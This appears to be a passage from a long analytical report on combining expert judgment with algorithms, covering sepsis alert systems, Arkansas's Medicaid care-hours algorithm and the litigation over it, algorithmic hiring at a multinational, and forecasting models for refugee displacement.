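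Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of 31,591 TREWS alerts across five hospitals over two years, whereas Henry and colleagues put the usual response rate at 6 to 45 per cent. Of the alerts they evaluated, 38 per cent were for confirmed sepsis. Some of the researchers built TREWS, and the paper lists a company, Bayesian Health, among their affiliations. The interviews covered one hospital where staff had responded well to the system, so they are poor evidence of how clinicians elsewhere would react.

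Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a study across several hospitals that linked TREWS to fewer deaths from sepsis, shorter organ failure and earlier antibiotics. The study compared patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert had waited longer, without assigning them to these groups at random. The groups may therefore have differed in ways that statistical adjustment missed, such as how obvious the illness was or how busy the ward was. A quick response may also help patients whatever prompts it, so the result is better evidence about acting on alerts than about having clinicians help design them.

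### How much clinicians' involvement explains

Mirugwe contrasts TREWS with Epic's first version and argues that designing TREWS with clinicians was probably a major reason for its better results. He concedes that the systems also differed in their training data, labels, settings and institutional support.

| | Epic, first version | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the label | Epic, using bills and the time of clinicians' interventions | Duke's clinicians set the thresholds and time windows | The developers, while clinicians' feedback delayed the alert |
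| Who receives the alert | Clinicians, at a threshold the hospital sets | A rapid response nurse, who calls the emergency doctor | The doctors and nurses treating the patient |
| What happened to patients | The Michigan studies did not measure this | Sendak and colleagues report no results | Fewer deaths when a clinician confirmed the alert quickly, but no random assignment |

These differences are too large for the comparison to isolate the effect of clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version of Epic's model. The same product can look useless or fairly good, depending on the hospital and on which predictions the researchers count, so a gap that large between two products would not show that clinicians had improved one of them.

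The claim that Epic left clinicians out is also partly an inference, because the published criticism concerns the company's label and inputs and does not show whom Epic consulted. Clinicians' decisions were in the data, since their bills and orders supplied the label and some of the inputs. A clinician who knew how sepsis care works might have objected to dating the illness from the first treatment, but so might a careful statistician. Epic's second version suggests that a better label and local training can fix much of what was wrong with the first, whoever proposes them.

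The evidence for clinicians' influence is stronger on smaller points, where a change followed from a specific request. Duke's clinicians had the alerts sent to a nurse instead of to tired emergency staff, and clinicians at the TREWS hospital had the alarm delayed until patients showed visible signs. Both decisions depended on knowing how the ward works, and nobody would have arrived at them by testing AUC.

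### Care hours in Arkansas

Doctors can dismiss a sepsis alert they distrust, but in 2016 nurses in Arkansas lost that kind of discretion over home care. The state's Medicaid programme, public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for helpers who dress and bathe elderly and disabled people so they can stay in their homes. For about 17 years, nurses had assessed each person and set their weekly hours of help, commonly up to 56, according to a case summary by midpage (2017), a legal research service.

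On 1 January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. It used an assessment to sort people into tiers, each with a number of hours of care that nurses could not change.

Suppose the algorithm puts two women in the same tier and gives each 30 hours a week. One lives with a son who helps her out of bed every morning, while the other lives alone and has started to fall at night. If the assessment doesn't cover these differences, the algorithm can't account for them. A nurse who visited both homes would see them, but under the new rules could do nothing about them.

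Many people's hours fell. Disabled residents who sued the department alleged an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours to about 32. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the residents, told KHOZ, a local radio station, that about half of eligible people had lost hours. Both figures come from the residents' side of the dispute.

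The litigation also exposed errors in how the software handled medical conditions, including cerebral palsy and diabetes, so some people received fewer hours than the algorithm's own rules should have given them. A nurse who could override the result might have corrected one patient's hours, but the error would have remained for everyone else until someone examined the code.

The cuts may have had causes other than removing the nurses. Somebody had to set the hours for each tier, and a state that wanted to save money could have lowered them or told nurses to award less. De Liban said that saving money was the purpose. Because the method of assessment and the allowances changed together, the fall in hours does not show how much the nurses' judgment was worth. Some people may also have had more help than they needed before, so a cut does not prove that the new figure was wrong.

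### What the courts decided

The courts ruled mainly on whether the state had properly told people about the change. In 2016 federal judge D. Price Marshall heard the case of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. He found that the department had not given adequate notice of the new way of setting hours, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), a statement from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented them.

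In a separate state case, a judge temporarily barred the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. The court accepted that the cuts threatened irreparable harm and that the plaintiffs were likely to win, but it did not rule on whether the algorithm measured need accurately.

In May 2018, state judge Wendell Griffen ordered the Arkansas Department of Human Services to stop using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule (Associated Press, 2018). According to the department's summary, he found that the public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change. The department then adopted an emergency rule and continued to use the algorithm. Griffen held it in contempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt decision by five votes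 to two because the emergency rule met the terms of Griffen's order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

These rulings therefore don't stop a state from taking the decision away from nurses if it gives proper notice. The department settled a later lawsuit over reduced and terminated care in 2023, agreeing to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). The settlement does not establish any fault in the algorithm.

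### The case against nurses' discretion

The main argument for the algorithm was that nurses' decisions had been subjective and inconsistent. Two nurses could award different hours to people with the same needs, and a person who received less would have no clear rule to appeal to. The federal Medicaid agency took a similar view during the 2018 dispute, when one of its officials wrote in an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Arkansas could not simply return to the old system, because its federal approval required an assessment tool.

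The argument is reasonable, since experts in other fields disagree too, as the radiologists at Urbanside found. But the court rulings did not rest on any measurement of how much Arkansas nurses had differed, or how much of the difference reflected needs that the assessment left out. If one nurse awards 40 hours and another awards 50, the second may be generous, or may have noticed that the patient falls at night. The state could have checked by sending two nurses separately to the same homes and asking each to explain the hours they chose.

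Consistency also does harm when the rule is wrong. An algorithm that mishandles cerebral palsy does so for everyone whose record has the same coding, whereas nurses' mistakes vary from one home to the next. But lawyers and programmers can find the pattern left by an error in a fixed rule, and correcting the rule helps everyone it affected. A nurse's unexplained decision to award too few hours, by contrast, may never be discovered.

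## What happened when a hiring system was meant to do without HR experts?

Arkansas officials complained that nurses were subjective, and employers have the same worry about interviewers, who may disagree about the same applicant. Some developers of hiring software hope to avoid this problem by predicting from data who will do well, without relying on recruiters' opinions. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman of VU University Amsterdam spent two years observing developers who tried this at a large international organisation, and published their study in 2021.

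The developers tried to exclude human-resources (HR) experts from the system but failed. Ignoring what the experts knew risked making the system useless to the people who had to hire with it, but the developers couldn't claim to improve on the experts' opinions if the system just copied them. Working with the technology also made both the developers and the experts question how they reached their own conclusions. After alternating between excluding and including expertise, the developers ended up with a hybrid practice that relied on both machine learning and the experts.

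Part of the difficulty is that a good hire has no fixed definition, and employers change their minds during a search. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a workshop where 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policymakers said that recruiters often go back to the business to amend a job's requirements and refine their criteria as they talk to candidates. A model trained before the search begins can't reflect those conversations.

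The two-year study explains how a plan to exclude experts failed. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that the hybrid approach produced better hires than the developers or the HR staff would have chosen alone.

### How a multinational scored its applicants

*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) gives a closer view of such a system in use at MultiCo, the researchers' name for a consumer goods company with almost 200,000 employees. MultiCo may be the same organisation as in the two-year study. This is an inference from van den Broek's *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), which draws on three years with one vendor and its main client.

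Every year more than 10,000 people applied for 100 places on MultiCo's European graduate trainee programmes. In 2018 the company replaced its standard online tests, such as logical reasoning, with games from an outside vendor. The scoring worked as follows:

1. In a pilot in autumn 2017, HR managers asked more than 350 current trainee candidates and 40 top-performing employees to play the games and record short video answers. They identified the top performers by their appraisal scores.
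2. MultiCo's data scientists built an algorithm that extracted the top performers' traits from the results. The games measured such things as task-switching, assertiveness and the ability to recognise facial expressions.
3. New applicants played the games and received a match score. A score of 95 meant that an applicant's traits matched those of the top performers by 95 per cent.
4. The data scientists used the pilot to calculate a fixed threshold, and the HR team rejected applicants who scored below it.

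Applicants who passed recorded a video interview. HR staff assessed the recordings themselves because they didn't yet consider the algorithm's video scores reliable. Junior managers then ran role-plays and a structured interview, and a panel of senior managers made the final choice.

MultiCo's HR team brought in the tool hoping to reduce managers' bias, and deliberately kept a person at every step of hiring so that mistakes could be corrected. Those who lost influence were mostly the managers, who knew the jobs but met only the applicants who had passed the games.

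### What recruiters and managers tried to correct

The fixed threshold didn't last. The management programme in Germany attracted so many applicants that recruiters could insist on a score of at least 85, but they couldn't be so selective for the supply programme in Britain, where a single threshold would have left managers short of trainees. The data scientists had calculated the fixed threshold from pilot scores, which didn't show how many people would apply to each programme.

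Recruiters also made exceptions for individuals. When a candidate scored just below the threshold, a recruiter might ask, "Can we give him a chance?" The HR manager worried that this was unfair to everyone else and asked the data scientists for thresholds that suited each programme but stayed fixed for the whole recruitment cycle. This would have still used the recruiters' knowledge of supply and demand while limiting favours to individuals.

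But a one-point gap may not have meant much. One rejected applicant opened a second account with another email address, replayed the games and got a high score. He may have cheated or benefited from practice, or the scores may have varied between attempts. HR rejected him again for gaining an unfair advantage. Another candidate explained how two people could beat a memory game by photographing the screen, although HR had told applicants that the games were impossible to fake.

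The sharpest dispute concerned a sales manager's intern. The internship hadn't required the games, but when the intern applied for a permanent position, he scored 30 per cent and the company rejected him. The manager, who thought the intern had already proved himself, was furious and argued that human assessment should take priority. HR replied that everyone had to meet the same standard.

The manager had watched the intern work for months and so had information that the games didn't measure. This information is more like Meehl's broken leg than a hunch after a short interview, because colleagues could have confirmed how the intern performed. But a manager may also simply like an intern, and other applicants had no chance to impress anyone this way. MultiCo could have asked for evidence of the intern's results before deciding whether to make an exception.

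Other managers feared the company would end up "cloning people" by matching every applicant to one profile. Some responded by looking for traits the games didn't measure. One checked whether candidates who took the lead also let others speak.

### Why the data could not settle the argument

In spring 2019, the head of the data team reported that human assessors had turned down some applicants with match scores of 92. The HR manager asked whether the tool worked, while the head of the data team asked whether the human assessment did. They couldn't answer either question because nobody knew how the rejected applicants would have performed.

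This is the problem of selective labels, which also affected the study of bleeding patients. At MultiCo it looked like this:

| | Assessors favour the applicant | Assessors do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above the threshold** | Hired, so the company can observe performance | Rejected, performance unknown |
| **Score below the threshold** | Rejected, performance unknown | Rejected, performance unknown |

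The company could observe performance only for trainees whom both the tool and the assessors had selected. If the match score were worthless but the assessors were excellent, the new trainees would all have high scores and most would do well, so the tool would appear to work. The records could look much the same if the tool were excellent and the assessors were worthless.

Exceptions gave some information about the missing groups. One applicant to the Spanish sales programme got past the screening because recruiters hadn't started using the algorithm for everyone at the same time. He scored 83 on the games and 69 on the video, which would later have led to his rejection, yet he was the only applicant to that programme to receive an offer. He declined it, so MultiCo never learned whether he would have done the job well. The intern was an even rarer case, a rejected applicant whose work a manager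 had already seen.

The data team regarded such inconsistency as contamination because it spoiled the comparison of applicants before and after the tool arrived. But inconsistency can be useful. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* presents a formal model in which noisy, or inconsistent, human decisions help an algorithm learn. If interviewers always reject quiet applicants, the company has no record of how quiet employees perform, whereas inconsistent interviewers occasionally hire one and give the algorithm data to learn from. According to the model, an algorithm can remove human bias from past decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise, it will reproduce the bias or make it worse.

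A company could create such evidence by letting a random sample of low scorers through to the later stages without showing assessors their scores. Recruiters' own exceptions are less informative because recruiters pick the low scorers they find promising. But with only 100 posts a year, MultiCo might need several years to learn much about the few low scorers it hired.

Even performance data would have been open to dispute, because MultiCo had defined success by managers' appraisals, so the label was still expert opinion. If managers gave better appraisals to people like themselves, the top performers' profile would include that preference, and the tool would apply it to more than 10,000 applicants.

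### The evidence against the assessors

The pilot gave HR good reason to doubt its assessors. They tended to choose more extraverted candidates, but the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers took this as a sign of bias and mentioned it at every final panel. Some managers already suspected themselves of bias. One told colleagues that he had dismissed a candidate as soon as the man walked in, because of his appearance and the way he walked and spoke, and invited them to challenge his judgment.

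The finding is plausible, but it is based on 40 top performers. The vendor's software assessed more than 150 skills and traits. Even if none of them were related to performance, about seven or eight would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance.

A less obvious problem also arises if assessors favoured extraverts, because quiet candidates then had to be better in other ways to be hired. Quiet employees would perform better on average, even if being quiet didn't help their work. That difference would confirm that the assessors were biased, but an algorithm that matched applicants to the top performers would learn to favour quiet people in general, including those without the other strengths. The pneumonia model made the same kind of mistake about asthma.

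Two later papers by the same researchers describe how AI hiring tools affect the balance between HR and other experts. *Is There Fairness in AI?* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2025) reports that HR's approach to fairness displaced those of other experts when AI was used, because the tool and HR's responsibility for fairness reinforced each other. *Hiring algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2024), a book chapter, reports that HR staff gained influence over managers who valued the algorithm's scores, but spent more of their time supporting the algorithm and had fewer chances to use and develop their own expertise.

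### How well hiring models predict performance

Research on machine learning in hiring is more favourable than MultiCo's experience suggests. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviews nearly 20 studies and concludes that the evidence supports using machine learning in hiring. Models' scores for applications and interviews agree with human ratings about as well as two human raters agree with each other, with a correlation of about 0.60. Almost all the studies looked at differences between groups of applicants and found that the models did not increase them.

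Agreement with raters is a modest standard if the raters' judgement is the problem, so studies of how well scores predict job performance matter more. Campion puts that correlation at about 0.20, similar to tests of mental ability, or 0.40 after statistical corrections. Such corrections typically allow for unreliable performance ratings and for the lack of ratings for rejected applicants. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two applicants would be the better performer about 56 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.20, and about 63 per cent of the time at 0.40.

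A small advantage can be valuable to a company that hires thousands of people, but it gives a recruiter little reason to treat one applicant's score as decisive. Campion also notes that models' personality estimates can agree with questionnaires, but that nobody has yet shown the estimates to predict job performance. That is a particular concern for games meant to measure social and emotional traits. Very high extraversion may be as much of a drawback as very low, so measuring how closely someone matches an average profile may miss what matters.

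Campion goes too far in describing machine learning as incapable of subjectivity and bias. A model trained to predict supervisors' ratings can learn the supervisors' biases and apply them consistently, even though it doesn't get tired or dislike an accent.

### Managers who overrode a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) provides the strongest evidence for limiting managers' discretion. The study covered 15 firms that adopted a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers could ignore it. Because the firms introduced the test at different times in different places, the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 15 per cent longer.

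The researchers then looked at exceptions, cases in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If most exceptions had been made for good reasons, such as an impressive interview, these managers' hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

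Managers who stepped in to hire workers themselves were probably not accepting shorter stays in return for better workers. HR Dive, a trade publication, covers what appears to be the same research and reports that the workers these managers hired were as productive as the algorithm's choices.

These results are more persuasive than the evidence from MultiCo because they cover many managers and measure what happened after hiring. They also agree with Meehl's comparisons of formulas and clinicians. But managers were not randomly assigned to make exceptions. A manager at an unpleasant workplace might lose both the best applicants and the new employees, although the researchers tried to account for such differences.

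It is also unclear how much expertise the managers had. Julie Moreland, an executive at Peoplematter, estimated that about a third of hiring managers give job tests too little weight, and thought this might be partly because high turnover leaves inexperienced managers in charge. The study supports following the test by default in high-turnover service jobs. It provides much less evidence about managers who have supervised an applicant for months, and the average result doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

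### AI interviews with recruiters deciding

Recent experiments divide the work between software and recruiters in other ways. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire, based on the interview and a standardised test.

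Per applicant, AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more people still employed after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results. The last two increases are almost the same, so the recruiters were able to hire more people without a visible fall in the share who stayed a month.

The transcripts suggest why. The AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision, and recruiters rated those applicants' interview performance higher. The recruiters were wrong about how well AI would interview, but they could still make good use of the information it collected. The experiment didn't compare their decisions with an algorithm's, and a month is a short time to judge an employee.

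*A Brave New World of Hiring*, another field experiment, compared an AI assessment with recruiters' judgments of interviews in which applicants recorded their answers with no interviewer present. The AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in finding jobs substantially better than recruiters did, and recruiters showed several cognitive biases.

Following applicants into the wider labour market partly avoids the problem of selective labels, because someone whom one employer rejects may find work elsewhere. But getting a job doesn't show that a person does it well. Who gets hired also depends partly on other employers' preferences, so if many of them share a prejudice, a model with the same prejudice will predict employment more accurately.

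The choice of outcome matters in other experiments too. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* found that candidates selected by machine learning for white-collar jobs were 14 per cent more likely to pass interviews, which shows that interviewers liked them. In *Improving AI Hiring*, 190researchblog describes an experiment that used a measure closer to the work itself. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler trained a model to predict the productivity of microfinance loan officers. They added measures of applicants' behaviour because employers often have too little data on their employees to train a good model. MultiCo, with its 40 top performers, had a similar problem.

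### When people adopt a biased recommendation

Leaving the decision to a recruiter protects applicants only if the recruiter is willing to disagree with the software. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* suggests that many aren't. The figure matches the result of an experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations with simulated AI advice. They chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favoured one race, they chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time.

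The headline overstates the result. The 90 per cent is a maximum, and the participants were recruited online, so the experiment can't show what experienced recruiters would do. The result is still worrying, because the participants showed no racial preference overall unless the software's advice was biased.

Advice can also lead people to fairer decisions. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) describes a study of HR professionals which found that AI designed to promote inclusion can reduce discrimination against disabled applicants in realistic recruitment scenarios. In both studies the advice changed people's choices, so the software's recommendations still need checking even when a person makes the final decision.

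### The same tool at many employers

A recruiter who does challenge a score can correct it for only one employer. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of more than 4 million applications submitted between 2018 and 2022 for nearly 2,000 positions. All the applicants played games made by one company, Pymetrics. Like MultiCo's games, these were meant to measure soft skills.

Suppose four employers each reject half their applicants. If their decisions are independent, someone who applies to all four has about a 6 per cent chance of being rejected everywhere. If all four use the same score and the same threshold, the chance is 50 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that applicants in the Pymetrics data were rejected from every position they applied to more often than independent decisions would predict. In data from the largest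 earlier study of hiring outcomes, assuming independence predicted the rate of rejection everywhere well.

Some applicants may fail everywhere because they are poorly qualified, so the pattern doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. But it does make an error more harmful. When recruiters at different companies make different mistakes, an applicant underrated by one may impress another. A shared tool can take away that second chance. The sales manager who stood up for his intern could have done nothing about the intern's score at another company.

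VU Amsterdam's *Collaborative AI*, which gives advice based on four years of field research, describes how a complex algorithm for matching candidates to jobs failed because it didn't fit the way recruiters worked. A simpler tool succeeded by pointing out candidates the recruiters had overlooked. Such a tool leads recruiters to reconsider people they would otherwise have rejected, and if the company hires some of them, it learns how they perform.

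The way a tool presents these candidates can still mislead recruiters. *Humble AI in the real-world* describes a tool that listed applicants the model was unsure about separately from those it ranked highly. A participant at the designers' workshop warned that recruiters might read the model's uncertainty as a weakness in the applicant. The designers are considering one list for both groups.

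## What do field experts add to forecasts of displacement and hunger?

An aid agency that forecasts how many displaced people will reach a region next month can count them when they arrive, whereas MultiCo couldn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have done the job. The agency should therefore be able to test whether local knowledge improves the forecast, but agencies seldom run such tests, and the counts have gaps.

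### Goat prices in Somalia

In 2017 staff at UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, were watching a drought in Somalia that resembled the one in 2011, when more people fled than the agency's emergency response could handle. According to UNHCR's *1. Introduction* to Project Jetson, the Somalia office asked the agency's Innovation Service for help planning for different numbers of displaced people, and the Innovation Service decided to try machine learning.

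The team took some of its variables from published research and others from staff who knew the region. In interviews, refugees suggested adding the prices of a drum of water and a local goat. UNHCR's *2. Input Data* (2020) gives their explanation that families sell their goats before they flee because goats cope badly with extreme weather and may die on the road for lack of water or pasture. When many families sell at once, the local market changes.

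A UN food security unit already recorded goat prices, so a data scientist could have tried them in a model without asking anyone, but would have had little reason to choose them. Goat prices are also an ambiguous signal, because herders may sell goats in a drought when they can't feed them, even if they aren't leaving. In that case, the price adds little information beyond rainfall.

The team couldn't use all the data it considered. A company declined to release its data on money sent home by relatives abroad, and records of cash aid covered only two years. Cholera cases were reported weekly and were hard to match to calendar months, though a later version in UNHCR's *3b. Experiment 2* includes them. UNHCR also lists its reliance on the opinions of aid workers and refugees as a possible source of bias.

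### Did the goat prices improve the forecast?

The main published results come from models that use all the variables together, so they can't show how much goat prices contributed. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, report how models built for Jetson performed in Somalia's 18 regions. They fitted the models to data up to the end of 2018 and tested them on the following 20 months. For comparison, they also made forecasts from past arrivals alone, without data on rain, conflict or prices.

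| Forecast | Error one month ahead | Error three months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a simple neural network) | 6,288 | 6,669 |
| Ridge regression | 6,389 | 7,015 |
| Average of all past arrivals | 6,437 | 6,512 |
| Random forest | 6,471 | 6,754 |
| Same number as last month | 8,594 | not reported |

The error here is the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses extra weight. One month ahead, the best model's error was about 2 per cent lower than that of the plain average. Three months ahead, the plain average beat every model. By this measure, adding data on conflict, weather and markets to a region's own history barely improved the forecasts.

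Goat prices could still have contained something useful that the models failed to extract. UNHCR documents a version that used each changing variable at six time lags, for the region in question and for all the others. It had more than a thousand inputs, but ten years of monthly records from 18 regions provide only about 2,000 examples. With so little data, a model can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns. One neural network had an error of 1,377 on the data used to fit it and 6,555 on the test data.

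The average error is also a poor guide to how well the models predict the months that matter most to an aid agency. In the data used for scoring, arrivals averaged 3,255 per region per month but peaked at 76,267. The models generally underestimated such spikes. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz point out that an average of past arrivals can never predict anything unusual, whereas a model that uses current conditions at least could. If families do sell their goats before they flee, goat prices should improve the forecasts most just before a spike. The team could test this by running the same model with and without goat prices and comparing the errors in those months.

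Gaps in the arrival counts might affect even that test. Observers record arrivals at checkpoints and camps, but they can't always reach areas where there is fighting. A month with no records could mean either no arrivals or no observers, so the researchers treated all such months as missing. This removed 53 per cent of the months in Sanaag, the worst-affected region, and some of those may have been the months when the most people fled.

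Field staff had a clearer influence on what the forecast was for. UNHCR chose a horizon of one to three months after consulting its staff in Somalia, partly because a response takes about that long to prepare. Staff also said that accuracy mattered most in regions with many arrivals, so the researchers kept the raw counts instead of rescaling them by region. The drawback is that raw counts give less weight to regions that seldom receive anyone, and such a region may struggle with 50 arrivals while one used to 10,000 a month may be ready for more.

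UNHCR was more confident in public. On its *Project Jetson* website, it advertised "75% to 99% accuracy" for the third version and planned to reduce human "interference" through automation. That range is hard to reconcile with the later tests, in which the best model's error was nearly twice the average number of arrivals. An engineer on the project had told UNHCR in an interview that early results were often "completely off".

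Smith reports in *Quantifying the effects of climate and conflict on forced displacement* that Jetson is no longer in operational use. A newer project described by UNHCR (2026) covers 25 African countries, divided into 6,225 grid cells. A model of that size needs variables that are available almost everywhere, which favours satellite images over local data such as goat prices in Somali markets.

Even a good comparison of a model with past averages doesn't show whether the model is better than the forecast an agency would otherwise have used, which is often an expert's guess. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz call that forecast the true benchmark, but many organisations don't record how they make such guesses.

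### The Danish Refugee Council's forecasts

Aid organisations write a humanitarian response plan together each year for a country in crisis, and many of these plans include a forecast of the number of displaced people. Kjærum and Madsen (2025), in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, looked at 140 plans and found that the forecasts were off by 22 per cent on average. About 70 per cent of them were too low.

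Kjærum and Madsen work for the Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation that has developed its own forecasting models. One of them, Foresight, uses more than 140 indicators to predict displacement in a whole country one to three years ahead. Foresight forecasts were also available for 123 of the plans. The average error was 23 per cent for the plans and 19 per cent for Foresight, and the median errors were 17 and 12 per cent.

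This is some of the best evidence that a model can beat experts' planning figures, but it doesn't compare the model with experts' best forecasts. Countries have no consistent method for setting the figure, and some may base it on a scenario they want to prepare for instead of the outcome they think most likely. The model's forecasts were also made after the fact, so it had an advantage over the planners if agencies had since corrected the data it used.

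The Council's second model, AHEAD, forecasts displacement within provinces or districts three to four months in advance. Specialists in displacement and in the local context helped choose its indicators, which cover conflict, food security, climate, development and the protection of civilians. Kjærum and Madsen tested it on 45 provinces of Burkina Faso at seven past dates, using only data from before each date. Its average error was 15 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for assuming either no change or continued growth at the rate of the previous two years.

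AHEAD therefore did better against simple alternatives than the Somali models had. But Kjærum and Madsen didn't test it without the indicators experts chose, so the improvement could come from the indicators, the statistical method or the more predictable setting. Burkina Faso's figures are for the total number of people currently displaced, which changes more slowly than the number of new arrivals each month.

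Many displacement datasets contain the same number several months in a row. Kjærum and Madsen suspect that staff sometimes repeated the old figure without a new count, so they built the model to expect repeats. A repeated figure also makes a "no change" forecast look perfect for that month, even if the true number changed.

Like the Somali models, AHEAD is less accurate in sudden crises. In the quarter of cases where displacement grew fastest, by more than 35 per cent, its average error was 34 per cent. Experts miss sudden crises too. Three weeks before the mass flight of Rohingya to Bangladesh began in August 2017, UNHCR rated the risk of an emergency there as medium. Its evaluators later found that the agency had little emergency stock in Bangladesh when people started to arrive.

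An agency also has to decide whether to act on a forecast. If the Council had acted whenever AHEAD predicted an increase of at least 1,200 people, it would have made the right choice 69 per cent of the time. In 17 per cent of cases it would have failed to act when it should have, and in 14 per cent it would have acted needlessly. With a threshold of 10,000 people, it would have made the right choice 90 per cent of the time.

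The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because increases of that size are uncommon. An agency following the model would have acted in 12 per cent of cases and made the wrong decision in 10 per cent of all cases, so large increases must have made up between 2 and 22 per cent of cases. An agency that never acted would have helped nobody, yet it would have been right between 78 and 98 per cent of the time.

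### Checking a forecast with the people it concerns

The Council doesn't want staff to act on the model alone. In Akobo, a town in South Sudan near the Ethiopian border, it worked with local peace committees to decide what should happen, in addition to the model's forecast, before staff take each step. The main cause of displacement there is violence between the Lou Nuer and the Murle, which tends to escalate after cattle raids, abductions and revenge killings.

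The committees named signs that usually come before an attack. People start to feel unsafe on the outskirts of town, and some move towards the centre. Young men disappear from the markets because they are preparing to fight. No satellite shows these things, and they may happen too quickly for a monthly dataset. The plan combines them with the forecast as follows:

1. When AHEAD predicts an increase of at least 1,000 displaced people, the Council mobilises staff, assesses needs and identifies the households that would need help.
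2. If people also begin to feel unsafe or move in from the outskirts, the peace committees start talks between the communities.
3. If raids, abductions or killings increase and young people mobilise, the Council warns the communities at risk and brings in relief supplies.

The order reflects how much harm a false alarm would do. A needs assessment is cheap and useful even if nobody flees. A public warning can lead families to sell their belongings and leave for no reason, or lead one side to attack first because it expects an attack. Local authorities may also see the warning as an accusation that they can't keep people safe.

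The plan's weakness is that the forecast comes first, so the committees' knowledge can stop a costly response but can't start one when the model predicts no crisis. The model is worst at predicting the start of a crisis, which is when people in the town might notice something before the model detects it. Letting a strong local sign also trigger the needs assessment would cost little.

Evidence that such signs predict violence comes from the Sahel, where monitors interview residents and local informants about their safety. Kjærum and Madsen grouped the interviews into 246 cases, each covering one area and one week. They defined a very violent month as one in the top quarter for violence, and tested a simple rule that predicts such a month when 40 per cent or fewer of the people interviewed feel able to move around freely. The rule was right 81 per cent of the time, but always predicting a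 calmer month would have been right about 75 per cent of the time.

Kjærum and Madsen could not test the forecast and the local signs together because the interviews overlapped too little with the displacement figures. It is therefore unknown whether the second check prevents more false alarms than it causes missed crises. They say evidence is still needed on what acting early achieves in such conflicts.

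### A model of return to Ukraine

UNHCR gave experts a larger role in Homecoming, a model that estimates how many Ukrainian refugees will go home and where they will settle. *Methodological Evolution and Knowledge Management in a Displacement Modelling Project* (Harbach, Suleimenova and colleagues, 2026) describes how university researchers developed it with the agency. Homecoming is an agent-based model, which simulates individual people and households following rules. The experts therefore helped write the rules, whereas the refugees consulted for Jetson had only suggested data for a computer to learn from.

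Each month, every simulated household compares the place where it lives with the alternatives in Ukraine and 26 other European countries. It gives each place a score:

score = base value + Σ (weight × factor) + special rules

The seven factors are safety, jobs, living standard, education, healthcare, utilities and social ties, each rated from 0 to 5. Experts decide by consensus how much weight each factor gets. A household moves only if another place scores higher than staying, after the model allows for people's reluctance to move and for their legal status.

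The weights can change the predicted decision. Suppose a household from Kyiv is living in Kraków and considers only safety (weight 3), jobs (weight 2) and social ties (weight 1) when deciding whether to return. Kraków rates 5, 3 and 1 on these factors, for a score of 22. Kyiv rates 3, 2 and 5, for a score of 18, so the household stays in Kraków. If the experts instead give social ties a weight of 3, the same ratings produce scores of 24 for Kraków and 28 for Kyiv, and the household may go home.

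In weekly sessions, UNHCR specialists advised the researchers on how refugees decide. An advisory board, which included Ukrainian officials and development banks, examined the model every two or three months. Sorting everything into seven factors made it easier for outsiders to criticise the rules. Special rules cover circumstances that a weighted sum would handle badly, such as the end of refugees' temporary protection in their host country, or conscription for men of military age. When the partners expected more attacks on Ukraine's power grid, the researchers temporarily switched the model from returns to new departures.

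To check the experts' opinions, the team recorded the source of each assumption on a shared wiki and rated the quality of the evidence. It noted disputed assumptions and returned to them when new data arrived. It also varied the weights to see which ones affected the results most, although this doesn't test whether the experts' opinions are right.

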